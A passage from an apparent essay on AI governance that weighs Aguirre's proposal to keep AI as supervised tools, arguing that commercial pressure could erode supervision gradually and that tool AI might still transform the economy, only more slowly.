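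The commercial pressure Aguirre describes would also apply to tools. A company that pays a person to supervise an AI saves money each time it lets the AI do a little more alone, so the tool could become an autonomous agent in small steps that each seemed reasonable. His proposal therefore depends on limits that governments can enforce on their own companies, and on agreements between rivals that now fear falling behind.

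Even if the limits held, they might not prevent a transformation. Karnofsky's imagined AI scientist could count as a tool and would still meet his definition of transformative AI. In the ten-task economy, output could rise a hundredfold with people still doing one of the tasks. The change would come more slowly than with autonomous machines, because people would have to check the results. Some of those who died during the delay might otherwise have lived.
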